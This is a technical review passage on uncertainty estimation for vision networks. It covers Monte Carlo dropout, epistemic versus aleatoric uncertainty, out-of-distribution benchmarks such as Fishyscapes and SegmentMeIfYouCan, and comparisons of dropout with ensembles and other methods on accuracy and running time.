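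*UfM* (2026) argues that conformal prediction doesn't suit a robot that estimates depth from video, because the robot has no calibration data from the place where it will work, and because its data are not exchangeable, since consecutive frames show overlapping views. Taking one calibration frame from each of many separate drives can reduce the second problem but not the first. Kuleshov and colleagues cite earlier work on online recalibration, which keeps updating the correction and doesn't assume that the data are independent draws from one distribution. Online recalibration needs the true answers during use, so a camera-only robot couldn't apply it to depth, but one that also carried a laser scanner could.

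*UfM* needs no calibration data. It compares the depths a network predicts for the same region as the camera moves, and treats disagreement as uncertainty. Combined with a learned noise output, it had an ECE 24% to 28% lower than an ensemble's on 100 indoor video sequences unlike the training data. The method does not guarantee coverage, and it assumes the scene is static. If a network places a wall a metre too far away from every viewpoint, the predictions agree and the reported uncertainty can stay low.

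## Scenes and objects absent from the training data

Recalibration on familiar images helps in unfamiliar conditions only if the network's own uncertainty rises there. Epistemic uncertainty is the kind usually expected to rise, and Kendall and Gal conclude that safety-critical systems need it to detect situations the model has never seen. If sampled weight settings agree on the training images but disagree on a new one, the new image is probably unfamiliar, and a vehicle can slow down or hand over control.

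Disagreement between plausible network settings does not always reveal a strange object. The settings may all give the same wrong answer, because a segmentation network must assign every pixel to one of its known classes. *The Fishyscapes Benchmark* (Blum, Sarlin and colleagues, 2019) shows a leading network labelling a tiger as a person with high confidence. Dropout samples only thinned copies of one trained network, so it may miss settings that would disagree. Ordinary sights such as distant cyclists and object borders also produce disagreement, so a strange object can be detected this way only if it produces noticeably more.

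### Smaller training sets and a foreign dataset

Kendall and Gal trained networks on a quarter, half and all of the training images of Make3D (depth) and CamVid (segmentation). They tested each network on the same dataset's test images, and some of them also on the indoor images of NYUv2. They averaged the uncertainties over all test pixels.

| Depth: training images | Test images | Rms error | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance |
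|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 m | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 m | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 m | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | NYUv2 | – | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | NYUv2 | – | 0.461 | 4.87 |

| Segmentation: training images | Test images | IoU | Aleatoric entropy | Epistemic variance of the scores (thousandths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
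| Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 57.2% | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half of CamVid | CamVid | 62.9% | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All of CamVid | CamVid | 67.5% | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | – | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All of CamVid | NYUv2 | – | 0.264 | 11.8 |

Quadrupling the training data cut epistemic variance on familiar scenes by 64% for depth and 31% for segmentation. This does not contradict Osband and colleagues' proof that copying a dataset leaves the dropout spread unchanged, because the extra images were new.

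For depth, the total uncertainty also rose and fell with the error. If the variances are in square metres, the square roots of their sums are 2.87, 2.21 and 1.81 m for the three training sets, about half the rms error in each case.

On the unfamiliar indoor scenes, the epistemic variance of the full segmentation network rose from 1.36 to 11.8, almost ninefold, and that of the full depth network rose from 2.78 to 4.87. Both changes are in the right direction, but other figures in the tables do not match the paper's summary well.

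According to that summary, aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on data unlike the training set. This is true of depth, where it went from 0.485 to 0.461, but in segmentation aleatoric entropy more than doubled, from 0.111 to 0.264. Epistemic variance grew by a larger factor, so it was still the stronger signal. The flat result for depth is not very informative, because the noise level is a learned function of the image and training on outdoor scenes does not determine its value for a living room.

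The same epistemic variance can also mean different things in different networks. The depth network trained on the full dataset had a lower average epistemic variance on indoor scenes, which were absent from its training data (4.87), than the network trained on a quarter of the data had on outdoor scenes like those it had trained on (7.73). If a team set an alarm at a variance of 6 for the smaller dataset, then retrained with four times the data and kept the threshold, the average indoor image would no longer trigger the alarm, even though the new training images contain no rooms.

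The fall in the depth network's uncertainty about rooms, from 15.0 to 4.87, is harder to explain. Kendall and Gal state in their caption that enough training data can explain away epistemic uncertainty, but not for data outside the training distribution. Yet training on more outdoor photographs reduced the network's uncertainty about rooms by 68%, slightly more than its uncertainty about outdoor scenes. The paper gives no depth errors on NYUv2, so it is unclear whether the predictions for rooms improved to match. The segmentation results are consistent with the caption, since that network's uncertainty about rooms rose slightly with more road images.

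The tables also contain only averages, which don't show whether the values for familiar and unfamiliar pixels overlap as little as a detector needs. An average of 11.8 could mean that the value rose ninefold at nearly every indoor pixel, or that it stayed at 1.36 at 95% of them and rose to about 210 at the other 5%.

### Living rooms and strange objects

CamVid's street scenes differ from NYUv2's indoor scenes in almost every pixel, and a program that looked for sky at the top of the picture could separate most of them without a neural network. The comparison also averages over a whole dataset, so weak evidence at each pixel adds up. Bayesian PoseNet's scene recognition was a whole-image test too. Dropout can miss even whole-image changes. In tests by Kahl and colleagues, its mutual information separated video-game streets from real ones no better than chance.

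A lost cushion on an ordinary road is much harder to detect than an unfamiliar scene. The cushion may fill a thousandth of the image, and the road, sky and buildings around it are familiar, so it hardly changes the average uncertainty over the image. The detector therefore has to distinguish the cushion's pixels from the borders of cars and kerbs, which are also uncertain.

Small objects also make false alarms a serious problem. If anomalous objects cover 0.3% of the pixels, and a detector flags 95% of those pixels and 5% of the ordinary ones, about 95% of the flagged pixels are ordinary. The usual scores for this task are average precision (AP) and FPR95. AP summarises, over all thresholds, the share of flagged pixels that are anomalous. FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels flagged when the threshold is set to catch 95% of the anomalous ones. Random guessing gives an AP equal to the share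 of anomalous pixels and an FPR95 of 95%.

### Fishyscapes

Blum and colleagues built three test sets for unknown objects, on which each method has to give every pixel an anomaly score. Static consists of Cityscapes images with pasted objects from classes that Cityscapes lacks, such as cows, sofas and aeroplanes, and some of the images also have synthetic fog. Web uses objects newly collected from the internet every three months, which makes it hard to tune a method to the test. Lost & Found has real photographs of small hazards in housing areas, industrial areas and car parks. The organisers keep most of the labels hidden.

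All the methods in the 2019 comparison use the segmentation network DeepLab-v3+. The last column gives the IoU on ordinary Cityscapes images.

| Method | Lost & Found: AP, FPR95 | Static: AP, FPR95 | Cityscapes IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 2.9%, 44.8% | 15.4%, 39.8% | 80.3% |
| Dropout, mutual information | 9.8%, 38.5% | 48.7%, 15.5% | 73.8% |
| Extra "unknown" class | 10.3%, 22.1% | 45.0%, 19.4% | 70.4% |
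| Dirichlet network | 34.3%, 47.4% | 31.3%, 84.6% | 70.5% |
| Feature density | 4.3%, 47.2% | 62.1%, 17.4% | 80.3% |

Dropout's AP was more than three times that of the softmax on both sets. It needed no examples of unknown objects, whereas the extra class and the Dirichlet network trained on the unlabelled regions of Cityscapes as stand-ins for them. Dropout lowered IoU on ordinary streets by 6.5 points. On the real photographs, it flagged 38.5% of ordinary pixels at the threshold that catches 95% of the hazards, a rate that would make it useless in a car. Blum and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is accurate enough for safety-critical use.

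Feature density measures how common a pixel's internal features are among those of the training images. It did best on pasted objects, but its average precision on Web fell from 78.9% in March 2019 to 41.9% in June, after the organisers made the pasting more realistic, while that of dropout rose from 52.1% to 54.7%. Some of feature density's earlier success therefore probably came from traces of the pasting.

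### SegmentMeIfYouCan

*SegmentMeIfYouCan* (Chan, Lis and colleagues, 2021) uses only real images, in two tracks with hidden labels. The anomaly track has 100 photographs from the web, with 26 kinds of unfamiliar object anywhere in the scene. The obstacle track has 327 photographs with 31 kinds of object on the road ahead, such as stuffed toys and tree stumps. These photographs show varied road surfaces, and some were taken at night or in snow. Scoring on this track covers only the road area.

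| Method (2021) | Anomaly track: AP, FPR95 | Obstacle track: AP, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 28.0%, 72.0% | 15.7%, 16.6% |
| Dropout | 28.9%, 69.5% | 3.7%, 50.6% |
| Ensemble | 17.7%, 91.1% | 1.1%, 77.2% |
| Maximised entropy | 85.5%, 15.0% | 85.1%, 0.8% |

Dropout was about as good as the softmax on the anomaly track and far worse on obstacles. If an obstacle counts as found when its overlap score exceeds 0.25, dropout found 37 of the 388 obstacles and raised 2,782 false detections, more than eight per image. The softmax found 133 obstacles with 1,494 false detections, and maximised entropy found 252 with 151.

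The varied road surfaces are a likely cause, and Chan and colleagues blame them for the poor results of methods that rely on the statistics of Cityscapes. In the same study, dropout did beat the softmax on Lost & Found, which shows German streets in clear weather, with an AP of 14.4% against 5.6% on the validation images. Snow or dirt on a road is unfamiliar to a network trained on Cityscapes, so high epistemic uncertainty there is correct, but the obstacle track counts it as a false alarm because the road is drivable. A planner that treated every unfamiliar surface as an obstacle would often stop unnecessarily.

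Maximised entropy trains the network to give uncertain outputs on objects from an additional image collection. Its large lead suggests that training on unfamiliar objects, even ones unlike those in the test, helps more than sampling the weights.

### The best detectors of 2026

*SAFe* (Delić, Runtas and colleagues, 2026) now has the best score on the obstacle track, with an AP of 95.5% and an FPR95 of 0.04%. In a view with 800,000 road pixels, this FPR95 means about 320 pixels wrongly flagged as obstacles, compared with about 405,000 for dropout in 2021. *LARAD* (Mu, Chen and Xu, 2026) reports the highest AP on the anomaly track, 96.6%, with an FPR95 of 2.5%, and like *SAFe* it does not sample weights.

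SAFe also uses feature density, with features from DINOv3, a large pretrained vision model whose weights stay fixed. Small networks learn how the features of each Cityscapes class are distributed, and a pixel scores as anomalous if its features are improbable under all the classes. A segmentation model, SAM3, then divides the image into objects. SAFe averages the scores within each object and suppresses them wherever SAM3 finds road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky. Suppression removes false alarms on unusual road surfaces, but it also suppresses the scores of real obstacles that SAM3 mistakes for road.

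High benchmark scores do not carry over well to new data. *A Dataset for Semantic Segmentation in the Presence of Unknowns* (2025) introduced ISSU, a larger benchmark with still images and video. Delić and colleagues compared detectors on both benchmarks. UNO and RbA use networks that predict whole object masks, while PixOOD, like SAFe, uses features from a large pretrained model. The ISSU figures are for detectors trained on Cityscapes and tested on still images.

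| Detector | Anomalies, SegmentMeIfYouCan: AP, FPR95 | Anomalies, ISSU: AP, FPR95 | Obstacles, SegmentMeIfYouCan: AP, FPR95 | Obstacles, ISSU: AP, FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNO | 96.3%, 2.0% | 55.5%, 92.9% | 93.2%, 0.2% | 66.3%, 90.8% |
| RbA | 94.5%, 4.6% | 56.4%, 80.7% | 95.1%, 0.1% | 76.1%, 68.9% |
| PixOOD | 68.9%, 54.3% | 11.4%, 73.7% | 88.9%, 0.3% | 92.3%, 5.1% |
| SAFe | 95.9%, 4.1% | 32.1%, 16.9% | 95.5%, 0.04% | 93.8%, 1.7% |

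UNO's FPR95 of 92.9% is close to that of random guessing. SAFe still performs well on obstacles, but its AP on anomalies falls by two thirds. SAFe is also too slow to use in a moving car, taking 7.7 seconds per image on a workstation graphics card, with three quarters of that time spent on the SAM3 steps.

LARAD needs only one network and targets a different weakness, familiar objects in the wrong place. A traffic cone is harmless at the roadside but dangerous in the lane. Even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty about the object's class would miss this hazard, because the network has seen many cones in training. Mu and colleagues cut objects out of Cityscapes images, pasted them onto the road and trained on more than 6,000 of the edited images.

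LARAD does less well on tiny obstacles, with an AP of 77.8% on Fishyscapes Lost & Found, compared with 93.6% for a recent version of PixOOD. It also still depends on the softmax, because the added part of the network attends only to places where the top softmax probability is below about 90%. LARAD may therefore miss an obstacle that the network confidently labels as road.

*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) tests on the full frame as well as the road, because scores computed only on the road ignore false alarms on buildings, vegetation and sky. Chan and colleagues warn that their benchmark cannot be used to certify a system for real roads, because its datasets are far too small to represent every type of anomaly.

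### Can the two uncertainties be separated?

Kendall and Gal's case for epistemic uncertainty assumes that it measures something aleatoric uncertainty does not. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori tested this assumption in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) by applying Kendall and Gal's formulas to four ways of sampling networks: dropout, DropConnect (which drops individual weights), ensembles of five networks and Flipout (which draws weights from Gaussians).

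One study fitted small networks to a noisy curve on inputs from 0 to 10 and tested them on inputs up to 15. The noise in the data keeps growing with the input, but beyond 10 the ensembles and Flipout predicted constant noise. Dropout and DropConnect gave too much epistemic uncertainty on the training range itself. On photographs of facial expressions, Flipout gave almost no epistemic uncertainty, even for wrong answers. Changing the sampling method also changed the aleatoric estimate, although noise in the data should not depend on how one samples the network. Ensembles were best at separating aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

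The experiments are small, and the face results come from a handful of images. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori attribute Flipout's result to its low-variance sampling, but they also ran it without a prior. Nothing in training then stops the weight distribution from narrowing to a point, so their result may be weak evidence of how Flipout performs in normal use.

In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the entropy formula to twelve methods, including Monte Carlo dropout and Kendall and Gal's combined model, on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. Images with high aleatoric uncertainty usually had high epistemic uncertainty too, so the epistemic estimate added little information.

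Some of this correlation is real. Ambiguous photographs are rarer in ImageNet, so a network has less data about them and both kinds of uncertainty should be higher. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

The formula probably contributes to the rest, because the softmax flattens differences between confident predictions, as it does in Bayesian SegNet's variance maps. If dropout shifts the gap between two class scores up or down by 1, raising the average gap from 0 to 5 lowers the average entropy of the passes from 0.84 to 0.08 bits and the mutual information from 0.16 to 0.005 bits, so both uncertainties fall together. The variance formula for depth avoids this problem because it has no softmax.

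Depth regression has a different problem, which is model bias. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue in a *Position* paper that unaccounted bias inflates the aleatoric estimate and lowers the epistemic one. If a network's design makes it place every distant car 2 m too near, all the dropout passes make the same error, and the noise output absorbs it, as Jordahn and colleagues describe. Jiménez and colleagues also argue that each method captures only some of the sources of epistemic variance. Dropout passes through one trained network, for instance, do not show how much the predictions would change if the network were trained again.

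*Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) finds that neither the entropy formula nor Kendall and Gal's approach of adding noise to the class scores separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. It proposes the uncertainty disentanglement error to measure this failure. It also warns that strict regularisation can make a network output aleatoric uncertainty when the real problem is epistemic, which non-specialists would easily miss.

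Aleatoric uncertainty often detects unfamiliar inputs as well as epistemic uncertainty does. *Position*, the 2025 paper on language-model agents, cites evidence that each kind of estimate does about as well at the other's task. A *Position* paper from November 2026 lists three studies, including the ImageNet benchmark, in which the aleatoric part of the entropy formula detected unfamiliar data better than the epistemic part. The doubled aleatoric entropy in Kendall and Gal's table is an early sign of the same effect, although epistemic variance was the stronger signal there.

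### Replies in defence of the distinction

Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be different quantities even if the formulas for estimating them are poor. *JUCAL* defines epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that perfect knowledge would remove. A person who knew exactly how often annotators choose each label for a blurred kerb would have no epistemic uncertainty about it, but still couldn't predict the next annotator's choice. This definition doesn't depend on how well current networks estimate epistemic uncertainty, and *JUCAL* keeps the distinction and calibrates the two parts jointly.

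Mucsányi and colleagues suggest estimating aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty separately, with two unrelated methods. They paired the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax classifier with the Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes. The rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. The Mahalanobis score was also unrelated to disagreement among human annotators, as an epistemic measure should be, and it was the best detector of artificially corrupted images. But it had been trained on corruptions of the same severity, and its advantage disappeared at the next higher severity.

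*Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR Semantic Segmentation Using Epistemic Uncertainty from Hierarchical GMMs* (2025) estimates epistemic uncertainty in laser scans from the distribution of features. This estimate separated unknown objects from known ones more clearly than the predictive entropy of an ensemble, which mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. However, its false-positive rate at a 95% true-positive rate (FPR95) was still 40%, which is too high for a usable alarm.

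Others keep the distinction but treat it as relative. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) gives the example of a coin toss, which is random to most people but largely predictable to someone who knows the coin's exact physical state. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise makes the distinction depend on the chosen class of models. For a fixed camera and network design, it is clear which part of the uncertainty is noise, but changing either can change which part that is.

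Epistemic uncertainty is commonly defined either as mutual information or as the uncertainty that disappears as training data grow, and these definitions can conflict. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* proves that no classification of uncertainty can always satisfy both. For example, if a network is trained only on roads, its sampled weights may keep giving different predictions for living rooms however many more roads it is trained on.

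Testing these positions requires cases where the true uncertainty is known. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026) compares estimates with a known value, the expected loss over all the functions that could plausibly have produced the data. Mucsányi and colleagues had to use annotator disagreement and corrupted images as substitutes, and they covered only classification.

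Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty matters little for some decisions. When Mucsányi and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs until accuracy fell below 25%, nearly all the methods still gave wrong answers higher uncertainty than right ones almost as reliably as before. On CIFAR-10, which has far fewer classes and smaller images, this ranking deteriorated along with the accuracy. A team that only needs to reject doubtful predictions can therefore test total uncertainty on its own data first. The separation matters more when the team has to choose a remedy, such as more training images or a better camera.

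## Dropout compared with other methods for quality and running time

Monte Carlo dropout needs no extra training if a network already has dropout layers, but in comparisons it is rarely the best method and often one of the slowest. An ensemble of separately trained networks usually gives better uncertainty estimates but needs much more training and memory. Several other methods need only one run of the network per image. In some tests, an ordinary network's confidence scores do as well as any of these methods.

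### The cost of extra passes

Kendall and Gal measured 150 ms for DenseNet to process one image of 640 by 480 pixels on a Titan X graphics card. Learning the noise added almost nothing to this time. Sampling was slow because DenseNet has dropout after every convolutional layer, so each pass repeats the whole network, and the card did not have enough memory to run the passes in parallel. Fifty passes often took about 50 times as long as one, or 7.5 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels just over 100 m. Kendall and Gal left real-time epistemic uncertainty as an open problem.

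As in Bayesian PoseNet, a system can run the layers before the first dropout layer once and repeat only the rest. If the repeated layers take a share s of the network's running time, then T passes cost

1 + s(T − 1)

ordinary runs. With 50 passes, this is 50 runs for s = 1, 25.5 for s = 0.5 and about 1.5 for s = 0.01. DenseNet is the first case and Bayesian PoseNet is close to the last. Kendall and Gal also mention ResNet, a common image network, as a cheap case, because only its last few layers contain dropout. The price is that the spread leaves out any uncertainty about the layers without dropout.

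### How the alternatives work

The table compares the running times of nine methods, where T is the number of samples and s is the share of the network that each sample repeats.

| Method | Extra training | Network runs per image | What the uncertainty comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | None, if the network has dropout | 1 + s(T − 1) | Thinned copies of one network |
| Deep ensemble | T − 1 more networks | T | Separately trained networks |
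| Sub-ensemble | T − 1 more decoders | 1 + s(T − 1) | Decoders that share an encoder |
| Test-time augmentation | None | T | Altered copies of the image |
| Evidential network | Training with a special loss | 1 | A learned output |
| Distillation | A teacher, then a student | 1 | A learned copy of the teacher's spread |
| Feature distance | Often a constraint on the features | 1 | Distance from the training data |
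| Stochastic depth | None, if the network trained with it | Up to T | Shortened copies of one network |
| Disagreement between frames | None | 1, plus the comparison | Different views of one surface |

The members of a deep ensemble have the same design but start training from different random weights. The system averages their outputs and measures their disagreement with the same formulas as for dropout passes. Gustafsson and colleagues attribute the success of ensembles to the random starts. The posterior of a large network has many separate peaks, and a few members can reach several of them, while dropout samples all come from one trained solution.

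A sub-ensemble repeats only the last part of the network. Landgraf and colleagues attached ten decoders to one SAM2 encoder and updated only one decoder per training batch so that the decoders would differ. But all ten receive the same features, so if the encoder maps an unfamiliar object to the features of a familiar one, the decoders will probably agree on the wrong label.

Unlike dropout, which varies the weights, test-time augmentation runs one network on copies of the image altered in ways that should not change the answer, such as flipping or rescaling, then maps the outputs back into alignment. According to *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), a study of vessel segmentation, borders and thin structures therefore tend to show high disagreement under augmentation even where dropout gives only moderate uncertainty. The user has to choose the alterations. Landgraf and colleagues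 included upside-down images because this worked best in their tests, though they warn that it may overstate the uncertainty.

Evidential networks for classification output evidence e ≥ 0 for each of C classes. Each class has a parameter α = e + 1, and S is the sum of these parameters. The probability of a class is α/S, and the uncertainty is u = C/S. With the 19 classes of Cityscapes and no evidence, every class has a probability of about 5% and u is 1. With 81 units of evidence for road, S is 100, road has a probability of 82% and u is 0.19. If the same 81 units are split evenly between road and footpath, each has a probability of 41.5% and u is still 0.19. So u measures a lack of evidence, and the probabilities show ambiguity between classes. The training loss penalises evidence for wrong classes only on training images, so it does not determine how much evidence the network will output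 for an unfamiliar object.

Distillation moves sampling from the vehicle to the training stage. Engineers build an ensemble or a dropout network as the teacher, then train a single student network to predict the spread of the teacher's outputs. The student can learn only from the spread on the images used for distillation. If the teacher's members have all fitted those images closely, their predictions hardly differ and the student has little to learn from.

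Feature-distance methods compare an input's internal features with those of the training data. Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) constrains the features during training and then fits a probability density to them, while SNGP uses a final layer that accounts for distance from the training data. Both need one run, but *Stochastic Nonlinearities Improve Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) notes that their uncertainty depends on the learned geometry of the features. If a network gives a lost cushion the features of road, the cushion's distance from the training data will be small. SAFe partly avoids this problem by taking its features from a much larger pretrained model.

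Monte Carlo stochastic depth drops whole blocks of layers instead of single units. Many modern networks consist largely of residual blocks, which add a correction F(x) to their input x. During sampling, a block outputs

x + (b/p) F(x),

where b is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A block with b = 0 passes its input on unchanged. A network with 16 such blocks has 2¹⁶ = 65,536 shortened versions, and each pass uses one of them at random. Müller, Rögelein and Stache (2026), in *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, derive the method from variational inference in the same way as dropout. They acknowledge that the KL divergence in their derivation is ill-posed, the same gap that Hron and colleagues studied for dropout.

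### Ensembles against dropout in 2019

Gustafsson and colleagues compared ensembles to dropout on depth completion and segmentation. For depth completion, they trained on 18,930 synthetic images and tested on 1,000 real KITTI images. For segmentation, they trained on 2,975 synthetic images and tested on the 500 Cityscapes validation images. They varied the number of samples from 1 to 32 for depth and from 1 to 16 for segmentation, and trained dozens of networks to measure how much the results varied between training runs.

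The ensemble ranked depth errors better than dropout at every number of samples. Its calibration also improved with more members, while dropout's did not improve with more samples. In segmentation, both methods improved with more samples, and the ensemble generally improved faster. The ensemble's calibration error fell sharply and then levelled off as its predictions went from clearly overconfident to slightly underconfident. Dropout was still somewhat overconfident at 16 passes.

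They also tested how close each method comes to Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, the slow reference method, on two toy problems using networks with two small hidden layers. Ensembles came closer than dropout. In the main experiment, they also came closer than two methods that draw samples by adding noise to the training updates. Those two methods came closer than the ensemble on the regression problem when the ensemble used a different optimiser, but they trained 256 times as long as one ensemble member. When they trained 64 times as long, the ensemble came closer.

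The comparison gives ensembles and dropout the same number of samples but not the same running time. Each ensemble member needs a full run, while a dropout pass can reuse the output of the layers before the first dropout layer. In the vessel study, a five-member ensemble took roughly four times as long as dropout. Extra passes made dropout's calibration worse on depth completion, but they might have narrowed the gap in segmentation. Gustafsson and colleagues tried only one placement of dropout in each full-size network, at a rate of 0.5, and concede that careful tuning might close the gap on individual tasks.

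### Five versions of a SAM2 segmentation network

Landgraf and colleagues report the quality and running time of each method. They used the smallest SAM2 encoder, ten dropout passes and ten decoders in the sub-ensemble. The table shows their Cityscapes results on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre graphics card. "Errors marked" is the share of wrong predictions with above-median uncertainty; random uncertainty values would give about 50%. The last two columns give the ECE on copies of the images with synthetic rain and fog.

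| Version | IoU | ECE | Errors marked | Time | ECE, rain | ECE, fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 76.6% | 0.95% | 76% | 59 ms | 5.09% | 3.09% |
| Test-time augmentation | 76.8% | 1.76% | 81% | 203 ms | 0.84% | 7.46% |
| Dropout | 76.1% | 1.30% | 80% | 656 ms | 5.33% | 5.67% |
| Sub-ensemble | 74.4% | 0.65% | 92% | 315 ms | 7.07% | 4.82% |
| Evidential network | 70.8% | 4.97% | 51% | 73 ms | 12.24% | 14.26% |

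Dropout took 11 times as long as the plain network, marked only four more errors in every hundred, and was worse calibrated in all three conditions. The sub-ensemble marked far more errors in half the time, but lost two points of IoU, possibly because each decoder received only a tenth of the training updates. The evidential network was fast, but it marked errors no better than chance. With a camera that delivers ten images per second, each image must be processed within 100 ms, and only the plain and evidential networks are that fast, even on this card.

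Dropout could probably run in less than 656 ms in this network. Ten decoders took 257 ms longer than one, so a decoder takes about 29 ms and the encoder about 30 ms. Running the encoder once and the decoder ten times would therefore take about as long as the sub-ensemble, 315 ms. The time could fall further, because Landgraf and colleagues describe a dropout layer just before the network's final projection. If that is the only dropout layer, a system could run almost the whole network once and repeat only the last step. The measured time suggests that they reran the whole network for each pass, so teams should check where the dropout layers are before rejecting the method as too slow.

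The methods ranked differently on calibration depending on the weather. The sub-ensemble had the lowest calibration error on clear images, but in rain its error rose more than tenfold and exceeded the plain network's. Test-time augmentation was the best calibrated in rain but worse than dropout in fog. This is probably partly because an averaged prediction can't be more confident than the separate runs are on average. Averaging therefore improves calibration when the network is overconfident in the new conditions and worsens it when the network is already underconfident. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so these figures don't show which occurred in fog.

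In fog, too, the method with the best ranking did not have the lowest calibration error. The sub-ensemble marked 89% of the errors, compared with 81% for dropout, 80% for the plain network and 77% for augmentation, but its ECE was higher than the plain network's. The sub-ensemble might still suit a system that only needs to flag doubtful regions.

On the indoor images of NYUv2, dropout reduced IoU from 43.6% to 38.2%, and augmentation cut the ECE from 16.8% to 3.0% without affecting IoU. Landgraf and colleagues did not test a full deep ensemble, and they tested only synthetic weather. They also did not apply temperature scaling to the plain network, although it improves calibration with much less computation than any of the sampling methods.

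### Depth models and learned variance

For depth, Landgraf, Qin and Ulrich (2025), in *A Critical Synthesis of Uncertainty Quantification and Foundation Models in Monocular Depth*, compared five ways of adding uncertainty estimates to DepthAnythingV2: a learned confidence output, learned variance with the Gaussian loss, dropout, a sub-ensemble and test-time augmentation. They single out learned variance as particularly promising, partly because it takes about as long to train and run as the ordinary model. It needs one extra output and only a single pass.

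Landgraf and colleagues fine-tuned a separate model for each dataset. Only the household-object dataset deliberately changed domain, from synthetic to real images. The study therefore provides little evidence about road cameras in scenes unlike the training images, which sampling is supposed to handle.

### Disagreement between video frames

A moving camera sees most surfaces several times, so a system can obtain several predictions of the same surface while running its network only once per frame. *UfM* does this for depth with a method called UfM\*, which had lower calibration errors than the older UfM method, which stores separate points. UfM\* groups the pixels of each depth map into 3D Gaussians, each summarising a patch of surface, and needs only 695 of them for one whole room. It uses the camera's known movement to project the Gaussians from earlier frames into the new image, pairs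 those that overlap there, and measures the 3D distance between the two in each pair. If the network places a patch of wall at 3.0 m in one view and an identical patch at 3.4 m in the next, the squared distance is 0.4² = 0.16 m². UfM\* adds a running average of these squared distances to the variance the network predicts.

The researchers trained networks on NYUv2 and tested them on 100 video sequences of other indoor scenes. The table gives two calibration errors, one for the stated probability that the true depth lies within 25% of the prediction and one for quantiles. Energy is given per image and covers only the uncertainty estimate.

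| Method | Calibration error, 25% band | Calibration error, quantiles | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of ten | 0.17 | 0.18 | 1,857 mJ |
| Dropout, ten passes | 0.24 | 0.19 | 1,854 mJ |
| Learned variance only | 0.24 | 0.19 | 10 mJ |
| Learned variance with UfM\* | 0.13 | 0.13 | 61 mJ |
| Ensemble of ten with UfM\* | 0.12 | 0.13 | 66 mJ |

Ten dropout passes gave the same calibration errors as no sampling but used 185 times the energy. Dropout was active only in the decoder, the weaker placement in the comparison by Rodríguez-Puigvert and colleagues, so it might do better in the encoder. Learned variance with UfM\* had 24% to 28% better calibration than the ensemble and used 3% of its energy. With the depth prediction included, which every method needs, its total energy is about a tenth of the ensemble's, going by the energy shares in the paper.

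In the last row, the system runs a different ensemble member on each frame, so ten members need no more computation than one. Storing all ten still takes 1,245 MB of extra memory, compared with well under 1 MB for learned variance with UfM\*. The method also processed 30 frames per second on a miniature car with a Raspberry Pi 5 computer.

UfM\* assumes a static scene and known camera poses. The poses in the main test came from software that tracks the camera while building a map, and the method tolerated modest errors added to them. Moving objects are a bigger problem on a road. A car that drives away between two frames appears at two different depths, so the two predictions disagree strongly even if both are right.

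By contrast, disagreement is zero for a surface that the camera has seen only once, so it gives no warning when a pedestrian first appears from behind a van. In that first frame, the system can rely only on the network's own variance.

The method also failed on forests, cities and driving scenes, where the indoor networks had almost no accuracy. Its uncertainty was far too low for the errors, and so was the ensemble's. If a network places everything between 3 and 4 m away when the buildings are 50 m away, its predictions can differ by at most 1 m but are wrong by at least 46 m. The comparison doesn't measure how well UfM\* ranks the pixels of a frame by error.

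### Dropping blocks instead of units

Müller and colleagues compared stochastic depth with dropout and DropBlock, which switches off connected regions of a layer, in three object detectors on COCO. Dropout had the highest accuracy in all three. Stochastic depth ranked detections better than dropout in all three and was better calibrated in two.

Most of these comparisons use different settings for each method, including the minimum confidence that a detection needs to count. Müller and colleagues found that this minimum had the greatest effect on the balance between accuracy and ranking, so it may account for some of the differences between methods. In the detector RT-DETR, dropout and stochastic depth both used the same settings of 20 passes and a drop rate of 0.2 in the last six blocks. Stochastic depth had a lower ECE than dropout (7.3% against 8.8%) but also lower detection accuracy (46.3%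 against 48.4%). Its ranking score, the average precision as the most uncertain detections are removed, was higher (0.78 against 0.73).

With stochastic depth, computation still grows in proportion to the number of sampling passes. Skipping a block could save computation, but the published algorithm computes the block's output and then multiplies it by zero. The method also needs a network with residual connections. On images with unusual weather, drawings and tattoos, its accuracy and uncertainty changed almost exactly as dropout's did, so there is no sign that it warns better of unfamiliar scenes. Linghong Yao and colleagues had earlier found that it improved both accuracy and calibration in segmentation. Müller and colleagues did not test segmentation, depth or relocalisation.

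### When a plain network is enough

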